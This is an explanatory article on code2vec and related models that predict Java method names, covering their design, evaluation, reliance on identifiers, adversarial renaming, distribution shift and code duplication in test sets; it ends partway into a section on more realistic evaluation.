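# Distribution shift and adversarial inputs in models that predict names for source code

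## How models learn to name code, and two ways they fail

Method name prediction is the task of predicting a function's name from its body, with the real name hidden. Machine-learning models learn to do this from large collections of public code. A well-known example is code2vec, a neural network for Java. Alon, Zilberstein and colleagues (2018), in *code2vec*, published it and warned people who try it on their own code that such a model learns names for code that is likely to turn up "in the wild", so confusing adversarial examples that are unlikely in real code can mislead it. They also put a demonstration online, and users of the released program can paste a method into a file called Input.java to get predicted names, according to the README reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *code2vec* page. Code that a person writes or pastes in like this is a custom example, and the warning affects how much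 someone can conclude from one such trial.

The warning covers two situations. Distribution shift occurs when a method differs from the training collection without anyone intending harm, for example because another company wrote it or because programming habits have changed. An adversarial example is a method that somebody has edited on purpose to make the model get its name wrong. Both failures start from how the model handles ordinary code.

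### What predicted names are for

Java programmers call a function a method. They choose the names of methods, variables, types and fields, and these names, called identifiers, are mostly for human readers. Alon and colleagues had two direct uses in mind for name prediction. The first is code review, where a tool can compare the name a programmer chose with the names the model predicts and flag a mismatch. *Understanding before Naming! Enhancing LLM-based Method Name Prediction with Code Summarization* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that mismatches are common in old code because people change what a method does without renaming it. The second use is search. A developer may look for a method called serialize in a class whose author called it toJson. Code2vec learns similar vectors for names that go with similar code, so a search tool built on it can find toJson when the developer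 searches for serialize.

Names are even more useful where none have survived. A compiler turns source code into a binary program and usually discards the variable names, so a decompiler, which turns the binary back into something like source code, has to work without them. *Decaf* (2026), a paper on neural decompilation, lists missing names among the most painful omissions of traditional decompilers. Hand-written rules can supply some names. For example, a variable passed to strcpy, the C function that copies text, is either the source or the destination, so a rule can name it accordingly. But according to a survey, *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (2026), such rules generalise poorly beyond the cases they were written for.

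A learned model can draw on far more cases, and they are easy to collect. Every method in a public repository already has a body and a name, so a script can hide the name, keep it as the answer, and produce millions of training pairs with no human labelling. For decompiled code, researchers also have to compile the same source into two binaries, one that keeps the names and one that has lost them, and then match up the variables. The drawback is that the correct answers are whatever names programmers happened to write. Liu and colleagues note that the reference names in widely used datasets can be ambiguous or overly generic.

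*JSNice*, which the SRI Lab at ETH Zurich released in 2014, was an early system for predicting variable names. It works on minified JavaScript, in which a tool has replaced the programmer's names with very short ones. Given a function with parameters a, b and c that calls b.open('GET', a, false) and then b.send(c), JSNice renames the parameters fileUrl, req and message. The minifier could not change open and send because they belong to a programming interface, so JSNice can use them to infer the other names. It chooses all the missing names together so that they fit each other and the names that remain. JSNice recovers 63.4% of identifiers exactly. The unchanged minified code scores 25.3%, because minifiers do not change every name.

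### How code2vec works

The running example in the code2vec paper is a short method with its name blanked out. It takes an array of strings called array, creates newArray with the same length, and loops over the positions with a counter called index. Inside the loop is a single statement:

`newArray[array.length - index - 1] = array[index];`

A programmer can see that this code reverses the array, though the word "reverse" doesn't appear in it. Code2vec gives the name reverseArray a probability of 77.34%, followed by reverse (18.18%), subArray (1.45%) and copyArray (0.74%).

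The work begins with a parser, which turns the method into a syntax tree. Inner nodes of the tree stand for constructions such as a loop, an assignment or a return statement. The leaves are mostly identifiers and literal values, such as 7 or true. From one leaf, the program climbs to the node where its branch meets the branch of another leaf, descends to that other leaf, and records the route. Two leaves and the path between them make up a path-context. For the statement x = 7 it is

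(x, NameExpr ↑ AssignExpr ↓ IntegerLiteralExpr, 7)

In the array-reversing loop, one path-context would start at newArray, go up through an array access to the assignment, and come down through another array access to index. It captures that an element selected by index ends up in newArray, but not where in the method this happens, because the model treats path-contexts as an unordered bag. Since any two leaves define a path, the number of paths grows with the square of the number of leaves. The authors therefore limited the length and width of paths and sampled up to 200 path-contexts from each method, about the number in an average method.

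Numbers come in through lookup tables. One table holds a vector of 128 learned numbers for each leaf value, and another holds a vector of the same size for each path. Such a vector is called an embedding. For path-context *i*, with leaves *s* and *t* and path *p*, the model looks up the three embeddings and joins them end to end:

$$c_i = [\,e_s;\ e_p;\ e_t\,]$$

This gives 3 × 128 = 384 numbers. The tables start out random, and training adjusts them. Each entry stands for a whole symbol, so newArray and oldArray have unrelated entries and the model has no access to the word they share. A value that never occurred in training has no entry, so the placeholder UNK replaces it.

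At this point the three parts merely sit side by side. A fully connected layer mixes them:

$$\tilde{c}_i = \tanh(W c_i)$$

Here *W* is a matrix of learned weights, the same for every path-context, and tanh squeezes each number to between −1 and 1. The mixing matters because a path may be informative only when it joins certain words.

Up to 200 vectors now have to become one. The model scores each of them by its dot product with a learned vector *a*, and turns the scores into attention weights:

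$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(\tilde{c}_i \cdot a)}{\sum_j \exp(\tilde{c}_j \cdot a)}$$

The weights are positive and sum to one. In the slides for their talk on the paper, Alon, Zilberstein and colleagues work through a small case in which scores of 3.5, 2.8 and 1.7 become weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The weighted sum of the mixed vectors is the code vector, which stands for the whole method:

$$v = \sum_i \alpha_i \tilde{c}_i$$

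The weights must sum to one, so every path-context in the sum takes some weight from the others, even if it is irrelevant to what the method computes.

A last table holds an embedding $t_y$ for every method name *y* in the model's vocabulary. The model compares the code vector with each of them and converts the results into probabilities with the same kind of formula, known as a softmax:

$$q(y) = \frac{\exp(v \cdot t_y)}{\sum_{y'} \exp(v \cdot t_{y'})}$$

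In the running example, reverseArray is 4.25 times as probable as reverse, so its dot product is larger by about 1.45, the natural logarithm of 4.25. The formula compares known names with one another and has no option for "none of these". Even for a method unlike anything in the training data, the percentages add up to 100, and the top one can still be high.

Training makes the real names more probable. For each method, the loss is $-\log q(y_{\text{true}})$, where $y_{\text{true}}$ is the name the programmer gave it. For the prediction above, the loss is 0.26 if that name was reverseArray and 1.70 if it was reverse. Training adjusts the three tables, *W* and *a* together, in small steps that reduce the loss.

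By the slides' round figures, code2vec stores embeddings for about a million leaf values, a million paths and 300,000 method names. Name embeddings have 384 numbers each, so the embedding tables hold about 371 million numbers, while *W* and *a* together have fewer than 150,000. Nearly all the numbers the model learns therefore belong to a particular leaf value, path or method name.

### Training data and score

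The training data came from 10,072 Java projects on GitHub. Alon and colleagues chose popular, top-ranked projects, partly because copied code is less of a problem there. Variables in such projects also tend to have good names, and the model learned to rely on them. They shuffled the files from all the projects and split them into sets for training (14,162,842 methods), tuning (415,046) and final testing (413,915), so files from one project could end up in both the training and test sets.

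The score counts words inside names. A compound name such as countLines consists of subtokens, here "count" and "lines". Precision *P* is the share of predicted subtokens that occur in the real name, recall *R* is the share of the real name's subtokens that the prediction contains, and subtoken F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose the real name is countLines and the model predicts countBlankLines. Two of the three predicted subtokens are right, so *P* = 2/3. Both real subtokens are there, so *R* = 1, and F1 is 0.8. Order and capital letters make no difference, so linesCount would score 1. If the real name is reverseArray, the prediction subArray still scores 0.5 for the word "array", although extracting part of an array is a different operation from reversing it.

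On the test methods, code2vec reached a precision of 63.1% and a recall of 54.4%, which give a subtoken F1 of 58.4. This score is not the percentage of names it got right. It was still clearly better than the 49.9 scored by the best earlier model trained on the same data, which used similar paths and no neural network. The learned attention weights accounted for much of the gain, since a version that took a plain average of the path-contexts scored 49.4, and one trained to pick out a single path-context scored 38.5. Longer methods were somewhat harder, with scores of around 65 for one-line methods and 52 for those of eleven lines or more.

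Some of the remaining errors occur because Code2vec can only predict names that appeared whole in its training data, and the rarest 13% of names in the test data did not. For a method called findUserInfoByUserIdAndKey, it usually predicts only the main part of the name, such as findUserInfo.

The code2seq model (Alon, Levy and colleagues, 2018, *CODE2SEQ*) encodes each path node by node with a recurrent network and splits identifiers into subtokens, so it can represent paths and compound words that never occurred in training. It generates the method's name one subtoken at a time instead of choosing from a list. On code2vec's data, it raised subtoken F1 from 58.4 to 66.6.

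It is less certain that a few points of F1 mean better names. Liu and colleagues had six experienced people rate how well predicted names suited the real ones, then compared those ratings with the usual automatic scores, including F1. Ratings by large language models that were not shown the real names followed the human ratings more closely than the word-counting scores did. F1 gives no credit to a prediction that means the same thing in different words. This problem is smaller, but still present, when comparing one model's results before and after a change to its input.

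### Distribution shift and adversarial examples

Write *x* for a method body and *y* for its name. A collection of code then has a joint distribution, which splits into two factors:

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$$

The factor *p(x)* describes how often each kind of body occurs, and *p(y|x)* describes which names programmers give it. *Shift Happens* (2021), a paper on adjusting classifiers to new data, defines dataset shift as any change in the joint distribution between the old data and the new. Distribution shift in the naming task is therefore a change in *p(x)*, *p(y|x)*, or both.

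A change in *p(x)* alone is called covariate shift. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates it with a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do so in cartoons. The correct answers stay the same because a cartoon cat is still a cat. In code, this shift might come from a team that writes much longer methods than the average GitHub project or names its variables in Portuguese. It would not harm a model that had learned *p(y|x)* correctly for every possible method, but real models learn it only where the training data are dense and extrapolate elsewhere.

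A change in *p(y|x)* means that the same code can get a different name. One company may call a method getUser where another calls a method with the same body fetchUser. A model that fits the first company's habits perfectly will give answers that the second company counts as wrong, and reading the body better would not help. A new code base probably brings both unfamiliar methods and its own rules for naming them.

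Distribution shift doesn't require an adversary. *CodeS* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2022), a set of test data for distribution shift in source code, sorts programs by the task they solve, programmer, date, the tokens they contain and the shape of their syntax trees. Code changes in all of these ways during people's ordinary work.

An adversarial example, by contrast, comes from a search for inputs that make the model fail. The definition requires a model *f*, a method *x* that the model names correctly, so that *f(x)* = *y*, and a set of allowed edits, Δ(*x*). If some combination of those edits turns *x* into a method *x′* with *f(x′)* ≠ *y*, then *x′* is an adversarial example for that model. The edits must be limited because otherwise an attacker could replace the array-reversing method with one that sorts the array, and count the model's correct answer, "sort", as a failure.

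*Adversarial Robustness for Code* (2020) therefore requires edits that leave the correct answer unchanged. For the naming task, a natural way to meet this requirement is to allow only semantics-preserving rewrites, which change a program's text but not its behaviour. *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (2019) allows two: renaming variables and adding dead code, such as an unused variable declaration. Many other rewrites would qualify, for instance swapping two independent statements, but a tool must analyse the program to be sure that such a swap is harmless. Renaming and dead code need no such analysis. The attacker in that paper also tries to make the model output one particular wrong name, which is harder than causing any error. *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (2020) instead lets the adversary apply a sequence of *k* rewrites from a fixed list. A claim that a model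 withstands adversarial examples therefore always applies to a particular list of edits, and a model that withstands renaming may still fail on other edits.

Distribution shift is a difference between two bodies of code, whereas whether a method is an adversarial example depends on the model, since the same method can fool one model and be harmless to another. An adversarial example can also look ordinary. The array-reversing method has three variables, and with a vocabulary of about a million leaf values there are up to 10^18 ways to rename them, all of which leave a method that still reverses the array. Most of these versions would look absurd, but some would use names that any programmer might have picked, such as items, result and i. If one of these ordinary versions makes the model change its answer, it is an adversarial example that nobody would notice in a public repository, and the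 2018 warning about code "unlikely" to occur does not cover it. A good test score does not rule it out either, because the 413,915 test methods, each with the names its programmer chose, include almost none of these alternatives.

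## What the predicted name rests on

The programmer who named a method usually chose the names inside it as well. A method called getName tends to return a variable called name, and one called sendMessage tends to contain a variable called message. These words are often the easiest clues to the method's name when it is hidden from the model. Because code2vec is trained to make the hidden name probable, it can reach a low loss by relying on such clues, without representing what the code computes.

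Training on methods with misleading identifiers could correct this if there were enough of them. Suppose they were one in 10,000 training methods, or about 1,400 of the 14 million, and the model gave their real names a probability of 1% when the rest of the code justified 50%. This would raise the loss on each by ln(0.50/0.01), or about 3.9, but the average loss over all training methods by only 0.0004. Even a good prediction, such as reverseArray at 77%, has a loss of 0.26. Getting the misleading methods right would therefore barely reduce the training loss.

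### Hiding parts of the input

Alon and colleagues measured how much the trained model depends on each part of its input. They replaced one or more parts of every path-context with UNK and scored the same model on the same test methods.

| Parts left visible in each path-context | Precision | Recall | Subtoken F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both leaf values and the path | 63.1 | 54.4 | 58.4 |
| Both leaf values | 44.9 | 37.1 | 40.6 |
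| One leaf value and the path | 31.5 | 30.1 | 30.7 |
| The path | 12.0 | 12.6 | 12.3 |
| One leaf value | 10.6 | 10.4 | 10.7 |

Hiding the paths lowers the model's score from 58.4 to 40.6, and hiding the tokens at the leaves lowers it to 12.3, so the model depends far more on the tokens than on the structure that connects them. It also gains from combining the two, since the tokens-only and paths-only scores add up to only 52.9.

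The experiment hides more than variable names, so 12.3 is not the score for code with renamed variables. The leaf values also include types such as String, literals such as true, and the names of fields and methods that the code uses. Renaming the three variables in the array-reversing method would leave the word length in place, but this experiment hides it too.

The table also doesn't measure how much a method's structure reveals about its name, because Alon and colleagues did not retrain the model for the reduced inputs. They had trained it on path-contexts with all three parts, so an input with UNK at both ends of every path is very unlike its training data. The low score reflects both the missing information and the unfamiliar input. A model trained on paths alone might do much better than 12.3, and one trained on tokens alone might beat 40.6. To find out, researchers would have to train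 a separate model for each kind of input. *Abstract Syntax Tree for Programming Language Understanding and Representation* (2023) uses that design for code search, code summarisation and the detection of duplicated code, but not for method names.

Results for code2seq suggest that structure can contribute more than it does in code2vec. Alon and colleagues found that a version of code2seq without any tokens still reached around half the full model's score, whereas code2vec keeps only about a fifth. They found this surprising because code without identifiers, types or constants is hard even for a person to name. Part of the difference may arise because code2seq encodes each path node by node. Tokens still matter more than structure in code2seq, since leaving out the inner nodes of the paths lowered precision by only 5.16 points and recall by 4.30.

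### Three limits of the design

Alon and colleagues describe three limits of code2vec: it can predict only names from a closed list, it treats each token as a whole, and it depends on variable names.

The closed list is a minor limitation on ordinary code. Two earlier models could build new names from subtokens or copy unknown words from the method, but they did so in fewer than 3% of their predictions. The limitation matters more for an unusual method, because the list may not contain a fitting name.

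Because the model treats each token as a whole word, what it learns from methods containing newArray does not carry over to oldArray or arrayCopy. Similarly, two paths that differ in one node have unrelated embeddings. The problem is less serious for paths in practice, because more than 95% of the paths in the test methods also occurred in training.

Code2vec needs a lot of data because it has so many separate embeddings to learn. Training it on a fifth of the data gave about half the full F1, and training it on a twentieth gave 30% of it. Code2seq reduces the problem, but *JEMMA* (2022), a collection of Java code for machine learning, notes that code2seq's representation of each method is significantly larger.

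Alon and colleagues say that code2vec is usually less accurate when variable names are uninformative, obfuscated or adversarial, because it learned from well-named code. They suggest hiding some variable names during training, or first running a tool that predicts better names and giving its output to code2vec. Whole-word tokens make the dependence on names worse, because even changing array to arr, which a person would hardly notice, changes the embedding.

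### How much one token can count

Attention makes it possible for one part of a method to decide the name almost alone. As an illustration with invented scores, take a method with eleven path-contexts. Ten have an attention score of 1 and one has a score of 6. The attention weight of the last one is

$$\frac{e^6}{e^6+10e} \approx \frac{403.4}{403.4+27.2} \approx 0.94$$

Each of the other ten path-contexts gets a weight of about 0.006, so the code vector is nearly the same as the vector of the one path-context with most of the weight. The model will usually predict the name it would predict from that path-context alone. If one of that path-context's leaves is a variable, renaming the variable changes almost everything the prediction depends on.

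The weights depend only on the difference between the scores. Here the highest score is 5 above each of the others, so the largest weight is e⁵, or about 148, times each of the other weights. In a method with 200 path-contexts and the same difference in scores, the largest weight would be only 0.43. A single path-context can therefore dominate a short method more easily than a long one.

Weights in real methods can be much more even. Alon and colleagues show a method that checks whether a collection contains a given element. Its four largest weights are 0.23, 0.14, 0.09 and 0.07, so nearly half the weight lies elsewhere. But when they tested the trained model using only the path-context with the largest weight in each method, it still reached an F1 of 49.1, or 84% of its full score, so two tokens and the path between them are often enough to predict much of the name.

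A token can also affect the prediction through several path-contexts at once. Suppose a method has 20 leaves and one variable accounts for three of them. The leaves form 190 pairs, each giving one path-context, and 54 of these include the variable. With no limit on path length, renaming the variable would change 28% of the path-contexts.

### Deleting code while the prediction stays the same

Another way to find out what a prediction rests on is to remove code until the prediction changes. Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour (2021) did this in *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence through Program Simplification* with a tool called SIVAND. It uses delta debugging, which programmers normally use to find the smallest input that makes a program fail.

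SIVAND splits a method into parts and tests each part alone, then tests the method with each part missing. If the model still predicts the same name for one of these shorter versions, SIVAND continues from that version. Otherwise it splits the method more finely. It stops when removing any single remaining piece would change the prediction. The shortened code can be nonsense, but it must still parse because code2vec needs a syntax tree.

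Rabin and colleagues ran SIVAND on 1,000 methods, averaging 76 tokens, that the models had named correctly. Of the tokens it was allowed to remove, SIVAND deleted an average of 62.39% for code2vec and 61.22% for code2seq. The share for code2vec ranged from 15% to 98%, so some predictions depended on most of the method and others on almost none of it.

One example is onCreate, a method that Android apps use to set up a screen. Its body calls super.onCreate, the version of the method in the parent class, and then setContentView, which chooses the layout to display. Code2vec predicts onCreate with a probability of 1.0 to two digits. Removing single characters, SIVAND reduced the method to this:

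`d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate();}`

The model does not receive the first onCreate, since that is the name it has to predict, but it still gives this name a probability of 0.79. Earlier in the reduction, the probability was 0.98 after the tool shortened setContentView to View, fell to 0.46 while fragments of that line remained, and rose to 0.86 once they were gone.

SIVAND could remove about as much code behind wrong predictions as behind correct ones, averaging 64.8% and 62.9% across all the models Rabin and colleagues studied. This makes it less likely that the correctly named methods could be reduced so far simply because they were easy. That explanation was plausible because code2vec, trained on another collection of Java code, had an F1 of only 37.65 on separate projects, so the methods it named correctly may have contained unusually obvious clues. The model's probability was also a poor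 sign of how much evidence remained in the code, because it often stayed high until the last step before the prediction changed.

Models that don't use syntax-tree paths can also depend on a few tokens. Rabin and colleagues tested a recurrent network and a transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models, on finding variables used in the wrong place. SIVAND had to keep every occurrence of a variable for this task, but it could remove 94% of the other tokens for the recurrent network and 89% for the transformer.

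A shortened method contains enough evidence for the prediction, but other parts of the original might have been enough too. For a method that code2vec correctly names main, removing whole nodes of the syntax tree leaves an empty body and a parameter called args, while removing single characters leaves a call to something named Main. Code2vec predicts main from either shortened version. Like the experiment with UNK, shortening methods also tests models on code that nobody would write, so it does not directly measure how they use a complete method.

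Attention weights are only a partial substitute for this kind of test. When Rabin and colleagues took the same number of tokens from the path-contexts with the most attention, their selection included 64% of the tokens that SIVAND had kept for code2vec. Looking only at those paths can therefore miss a token that the prediction depends on.

### Using the token embeddings for other tasks

If code2vec's embeddings captured what identifiers mean in general, they should help with other work on code. Kang, Bissyandé and Lo (2019), in *Assessing the Generalizability of code2vec Token Embeddings*, tested this by using the trained model's vectors for leaf values in three other systems. They compared the results with those from random starting vectors, existing methods that use no embeddings, and GloVe, which learns a vector for each word from the words near it.

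Code2vec's vectors failed most clearly at identifying programmers. Kang and colleagues collected nine Java programs from each of 250 entrants in a programming contest and trained a recurrent network to recognise the author. Its accuracy was 39% when it started from code2vec's vectors, 50% with GloVe and 69% with random vectors. A simpler network that used weighted counts of words and short phrases reached 77%.

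Kang and colleagues scored the generated comments with BLEU, which measures overlap with the original comments on a scale from 0 to 100. Code2vec's vectors scored higher than random ones with two of the four ways of preparing the code and lower with the other two. Random vectors got the best score, 33.5, and code2vec's vectors scored 29.3 in the same setting.

To detect duplicated code, Kang and colleagues averaged the vectors in each piece of code and compared the averages. On a set of student programs, this method found 45% of the pairs that solved the same problem, but only 3% of the pairs it reported were correct. An existing tool that counts shared tokens found only 1% of the pairs, but 87% of those it reported were correct. In another dataset, the existing tool found 93% of the pairs that were identical except for names and literal values, while averaging found 81% with vectors from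 either code2vec or GloVe.

This is weaker evidence about method names than the deletion experiments. Kang and colleagues tested the vectors for single tokens, not the code vectors for whole methods, and they say their ways of adding the token vectors to the other systems may have been too simple. They found no conclusive reason for the poor results, but the results fit the way code2vec learns. Training changes a token's embedding only to improve the prediction of method names, so there is no reason for the embedding to keep other information, such as a programmer's style.

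### When identifiers are good evidence

Programmers also use identifiers to guess a method's name. Rabin and colleagues point out that a developer who saw super.onCreate would guess onCreate, because such a call usually goes to the parent's version of the same method. Sometimes two methods differ only in their identifiers. The statements `return this.name;` and `return this.age;` do the same thing with different fields, so a reader needs the field names to know that one method should be called getName and the other getAge. A model that ignored identifiers would be worse at predicting the names programmers choose. Rabin and colleagues accept that the shortcuts capture real patterns in code, and that it is difficult to learn enough of them to choose among hundreds of thousands of names.

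Code2vec can also distinguish methods that share most of their words. Alon and colleagues give three examples that each have a parameter called `target`, a loop over a field called `elements` and an if statement inside the loop. One returns true or false, one returns an element and one returns a position, and the model correctly suggests the names `contains`, `get` and `indexOf`. Tokens still help, since the path-context with the most weight for `contains` runs from `elements` through the loop and the if statement to the literal `true`.

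So relying on identifiers is reasonable in itself. It is harder to tell whether the model relies on them less when there is reason to doubt them. In the onCreate example, the developer's guess depends on the word super. A call to onCreate on some other object is weaker evidence for that name, though still some evidence, because a method that passes a call on to another object often has the same name as the method it calls. Yet after SIVAND had shortened super to s, the model's probability for onCreate was still 0.99.

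A name that directly contradicts the code is a stronger test. Suppose someone renames newArray to sortedArray in the array-reversing method. A programmer can see that the assignment only reverses the order, and will distrust the new name. Code2vec has no rule that gives the operation priority over the name. Both affect the same weighted sum, and the training data contain few examples in which they disagree. Dependence on identifiers becomes a fault here because the model may follow a name even though the rest of the code shows that it is wrong.

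The experiments with UNK and SIVAND cannot show how often this happens, because they remove evidence without adding conflicting evidence. A prediction that stays the same when most of the method is removed might still change if the remaining code pointed clearly to another name. Measuring that requires complete, working methods whose identifiers suggest one name and whose operations suggest another.

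## When ordinary code differs from the training code

Most code that people give to a naming model is ordinary working code whose identifiers fit what it does. It can still differ from the training code in its method bodies, the names programmers give them, or both.

### Where the differences come from

A change of naming convention alters the right names and leaves the bodies as they were. The Java game library libgdx contains this method body:

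```java
try {
    return renderRequested || isContinuous;
} finally {
    renderRequested = false;
}
```

Allamanis, Peng and Sutton (2016), in *A Convolutional Attention Network for Extreme Summarization of Source Code*, trained a neural network on libgdx. For a method that libgdx's programmers had named shouldRender, the network's first suggestion was isRender. That prediction has a subtoken F1 of 0.5, but it might have been right in a project that starts all such names with "is". *Suggesting Natural Method Names to Check Name Consistencies* reports several cases of methods that had the same body but different names because they belonged to different contexts or served different purposes. According to an investigation cited in *Learning to Recommend Method Names with Global Context* (2022), developers often rename a method without changing its body, apparently to make the name more consistent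 with others in the project.

A new project usually changes both the bodies and the right names. The libgdx method isBullet consists of one line:

`return (m_flags & e_bulletFlag) == e_bulletFlag;`

Programmers on libgdx put e_ in front of enumeration constants. The network trained on that project learned to skip "e" and "flag" in e_bulletFlag when it took "bullet" from the body, and isBullet was its second suggestion. A model trained on other projects would not have learned this convention. If it treats tokens as whole words, as code2vec does, e_bulletFlag may well become UNK, which removes "bullet" from the input. New words appear even within one project. In the projects that Allamanis and colleagues studied, an average of 4.4% of the subtokens in the test names did not occur in the same project's training files.

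Programmers also write the same operation in different ways. One might collect the active users of a website like this:

```java
for (User u : users) {
    if (u.isActive()) result.add(u);
}
return result;
```

One programmer might collect the active users with a loop, while another might write `return users.stream().filter(User::isActive).collect(toList());`. Both methods could be called `getActiveUsers`, so only the model's input, the method body, differs. Such differences can also arise over time. Java has had streams only since version 8, released in 2014, so a model trained on older code would have no useful embeddings for `stream` or `filter` in this role. Over longer periods, the right names can also change as programmers adopt new conventions.

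Teaching exercises differ from professional code in another way. A beginner might write this to find the largest number in an array:

```java
int m = a[0];
for (int i = 1; i < a.length; i++) {
    if (a[i] > m) m = a[i];
}
return m;
```

A collection of popular GitHub projects probably contains fewer hand-written loops than the code from a beginners' course, because professional programmers can call a library method instead. Its variable names are probably longer too. The right method names can also differ. If a teacher requires the name exercise4 so that a marking program can find the method, no model could infer that name from the method's body. In that case, both the inputs and the right names differ from those in the training data.

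Minifiers and obfuscators change the inputs deliberately, but usually to shrink the code or hide how it works, not to fool a naming model. In two different classes, `return this.email;` and `return this.phone;` may both become `return this.a;`. For someone who wants the original names back, the correct answers are still `getEmail` and `getPhone`, but the body no longer contains the information needed to choose between them, and more training cannot restore it. Longer methods lose less because the tool can't rename the standard library methods they call.

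An AI assistant that writes the array method might add a check that the beginner left out:

```java
if (values == null || values.length == 0) {
    throw new IllegalArgumentException("values must not be empty");
}
```

If an AI assistant adds extra checks and longer variable names, code2vec's inputs change. If the assistant also names the method, the correct names may change too, since its naming patterns can differ from those of the project's programmers. Code2vec's training data date from 2018 or earlier, before such assistants were in common use, so AI-written code is new to it. Such code could still be easier to name, because code2vec relies on consistent, descriptive variable names, which an assistant may supply.

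### How the split of the data hides the difference

Researchers normally estimate a model's accuracy on a part of their collected code that they set aside for testing. Because Alon and colleagues shuffled the files before splitting them, many of code2vec's test files came from projects it had trained on. From a project's training files, a model can learn that the project uses fetchUser where others use getUser, or that it puts e_ before its constants. The test score then benefits from knowledge that the model doesn't have for a project outside the collection. Splitting by project removes this advantage, because all of a project's files go into either the training set or the test set.

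For a long time, few researchers split their data by project. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Evaluation Methodologies on Code Summarization*, reviewed 18 papers on naming methods and generating comments. Fifteen had mixed projects across the training and test sets and 4 had split by project, with at least one paper doing both. None accounted for when the code was written, so a model could be trained on code from 2020 and tested on code from 2015.

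Each kind of split fits a different use. A random split suits a developer who trains a model on the well-named part of a project and applies it to the rest. A split by project suits someone who applies a trained model to a new project. *A Context-based Automated Approach for Method Name Consistency Checking and Suggestion* (2021) describes this split as closer to real use. A split by time suits a tool that suggests names while developers write new methods, because the tool can only have been trained on older code.

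To compare the three splits, Nie and colleagues collected Java code with its dates. For the split by time, they trained on code from before 2019, tuned on code from 2019 and tested on code from 2020. They cut all the training sets to the same size, removed copies from the test sets, and tested models on the methods that two kinds of split had in common. Across naming and comment generation, scores varied widely with the split, and sometimes the ranking of two models reversed. A shuffled test can therefore mislead even someone who only wants to choose between models. The naming models, code2vec and code2seq, were each trained on only 50,879 methods, compared with 14 million in the original code2vec experiment, so the size of the effect may differ for models trained on more data.

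In 2016, Allamanis and colleagues trained a separate convolutional network to predict method names for each of ten popular Java projects, using 65% of the project's files for training and 30% for testing. The average F1 was 43.6, or 44.7 for a version that could copy words from the method body into the name. Scores for the second version ranged from 31.7 on the search engine Elasticsearch to 65.9 on Liferay Portal, a system for building websites. When they trained one model on all the projects together, the results were significantly worse for every method they compared. They attributed this to the large differences between projects, which mean that training on one project helps little with predicting names in another.

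Alon and colleagues later retrained this network as a single model on the code2vec data. It took ten seconds to name each method, so they tested it on a sample of 7,454 methods because the full test would have taken about 48 days. The network reached an F1 of 33.9 on the sample, and code2vec reached 59.5. They regarded the single model as the realistic setting because a tool should be able to name methods from any project.

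The drop from about 44 to 33.9 does not cleanly measure distribution shift. The two tests covered different methods, and Allamanis and colleagues had removed methods that override an inherited one because their names are easy to predict. More importantly, the retest still used shuffled files, so the network had trained on other files from the test projects. The retest shows that one network for 10,072 projects did worse than separate networks specialised for each of ten projects. It might have done worse still on projects absent from training.

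The 2016 experiments included a simple baseline that compared the words in a test method with those in each training method from the same project and suggested the name of the closest match. It scored 40.0, only 4.7 points below the best neural network. This suggests that much of the project-specific score came from repetition within the project.

More recent work confirms that a project's own code is very informative. In *Assessing Project-Level Fine-Tuning of ML4SE Models*, Bogomolov, Zhuravlev and colleagues (2022) took models trained on a large Java collection and trained them further on one project. They trained on the project as it stood when programmers had created 80% of its methods, and divided the later methods between tuning and testing. They traced renamed and moved methods through the project's history to avoid mistaking old methods for new ones, and removed copies.

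Further training on the project improved the F1 of CodeTransformer, a transformer that also uses the syntax tree, by more than 15%. CodeTransformer did about as well after training on the project alone as after training on more than 15 million functions from elsewhere. Code2seq also improved with further training but still did worse than the more complex models. Bogomolov and colleagues attribute the gains to naming conventions and information about the project's domain, so the further training corrected for changes both in the inputs and in which names are correct.

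### Copied code

Splitting by project does not remove all the overlap, because programmers copy files from one project to another. *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code* (Allamanis, 2018) measured this copying in ten collections. Each file was reduced to its identifiers and literal values, and files were compared by Jaccard similarity, the number of items two sets share divided by the number in at least one of them. Two files counted as near-duplicates if the similarity was above 0.8 for the sets of distinct items and above 0.7 when repeated items counted separately. An inspection of 100 random pairs from each of two collections found no false matches. The method can miss copies in which someone has renamed most of the variables, so copying may be more common than measured.

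Java-Large, one of the collections, has almost 1.9 million files. When the files are split at random, about 24.1% of the test files have a near-duplicate in the training set. The share is 8.9% with the collection's original split, which is by project.

Allamanis then trained code2vec on a random split of Java-Large. He scored it on the test set twice, once including files duplicated in the training data and once excluding them.

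| Model and measure | Test includes copies of training files | Test without copies | Copies also removed from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code2vec, subtoken F1 | 50.98 | 44.71 | 46.04 |
| Code2vec, precision | 58.92 | 53.00 | 54.51 |
| Code2vec, recall | 44.93 | 38.67 | 39.85 |
| JSNice, accuracy | 55.04 | 34.44 | 29.41 |

The same code2vec model loses more than six points of F1 when its test contains only new files. Allamanis describes a score distorted by copies as a weighted average, which makes it possible to estimate how well the model did on the copied files. If a share *d* of the test consists of copies, then approximately

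$$F_{\text{reported}} = (1-d)\,F_{\text{new}} + d\,F_{\text{copied}}$$

With *d* = 0.241, the two code2vec scores imply an F1 of around 71 on copied files, compared with 44.71 on new ones. This estimate is rough because subtoken F1 is not a simple average over files, but it shows how a minority of familiar files can raise the overall score. Subtracting six points from code2vec's original score of 58.4 would be a mistake because that score came from another collection.

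JSNice lost even more, 20.6 points. Allamanis found a similar pattern in a small model that predicts the next token in JavaScript. When copies were removed, its overall accuracy fell from 55.1% to 49.1%, and its accuracy on identifiers fell from 17.7% to 8.6%. Most identifiers are rare, so a model may have seen them only in a copied file. Duplication is therefore especially troublesome for naming models, which both take identifiers as input and predict them.

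Whether copies belong in a test depends on the intended use. JSNice's developers told Allamanis that people often submit JavaScript that bundles together parts of various projects and libraries. These users need JSNice to recognise known code, among other things, so a test without copies would underestimate how useful it is to them. For a programmer who wants a name for a method she has just written, the lower score from a test without copies is the relevant one.

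### Code2vec under more realistic conditions

Even without copied files, a large share of methods are easy to name. *Machine Learning Based Recommendation of Method Names* (Jiang, Liu and Jiang, 2019) tested code2vec on a new dataset and then under settings closer to actual use. Changing the dataset made no significant difference to the model's performance, but the more realistic settings reduced it significantly.

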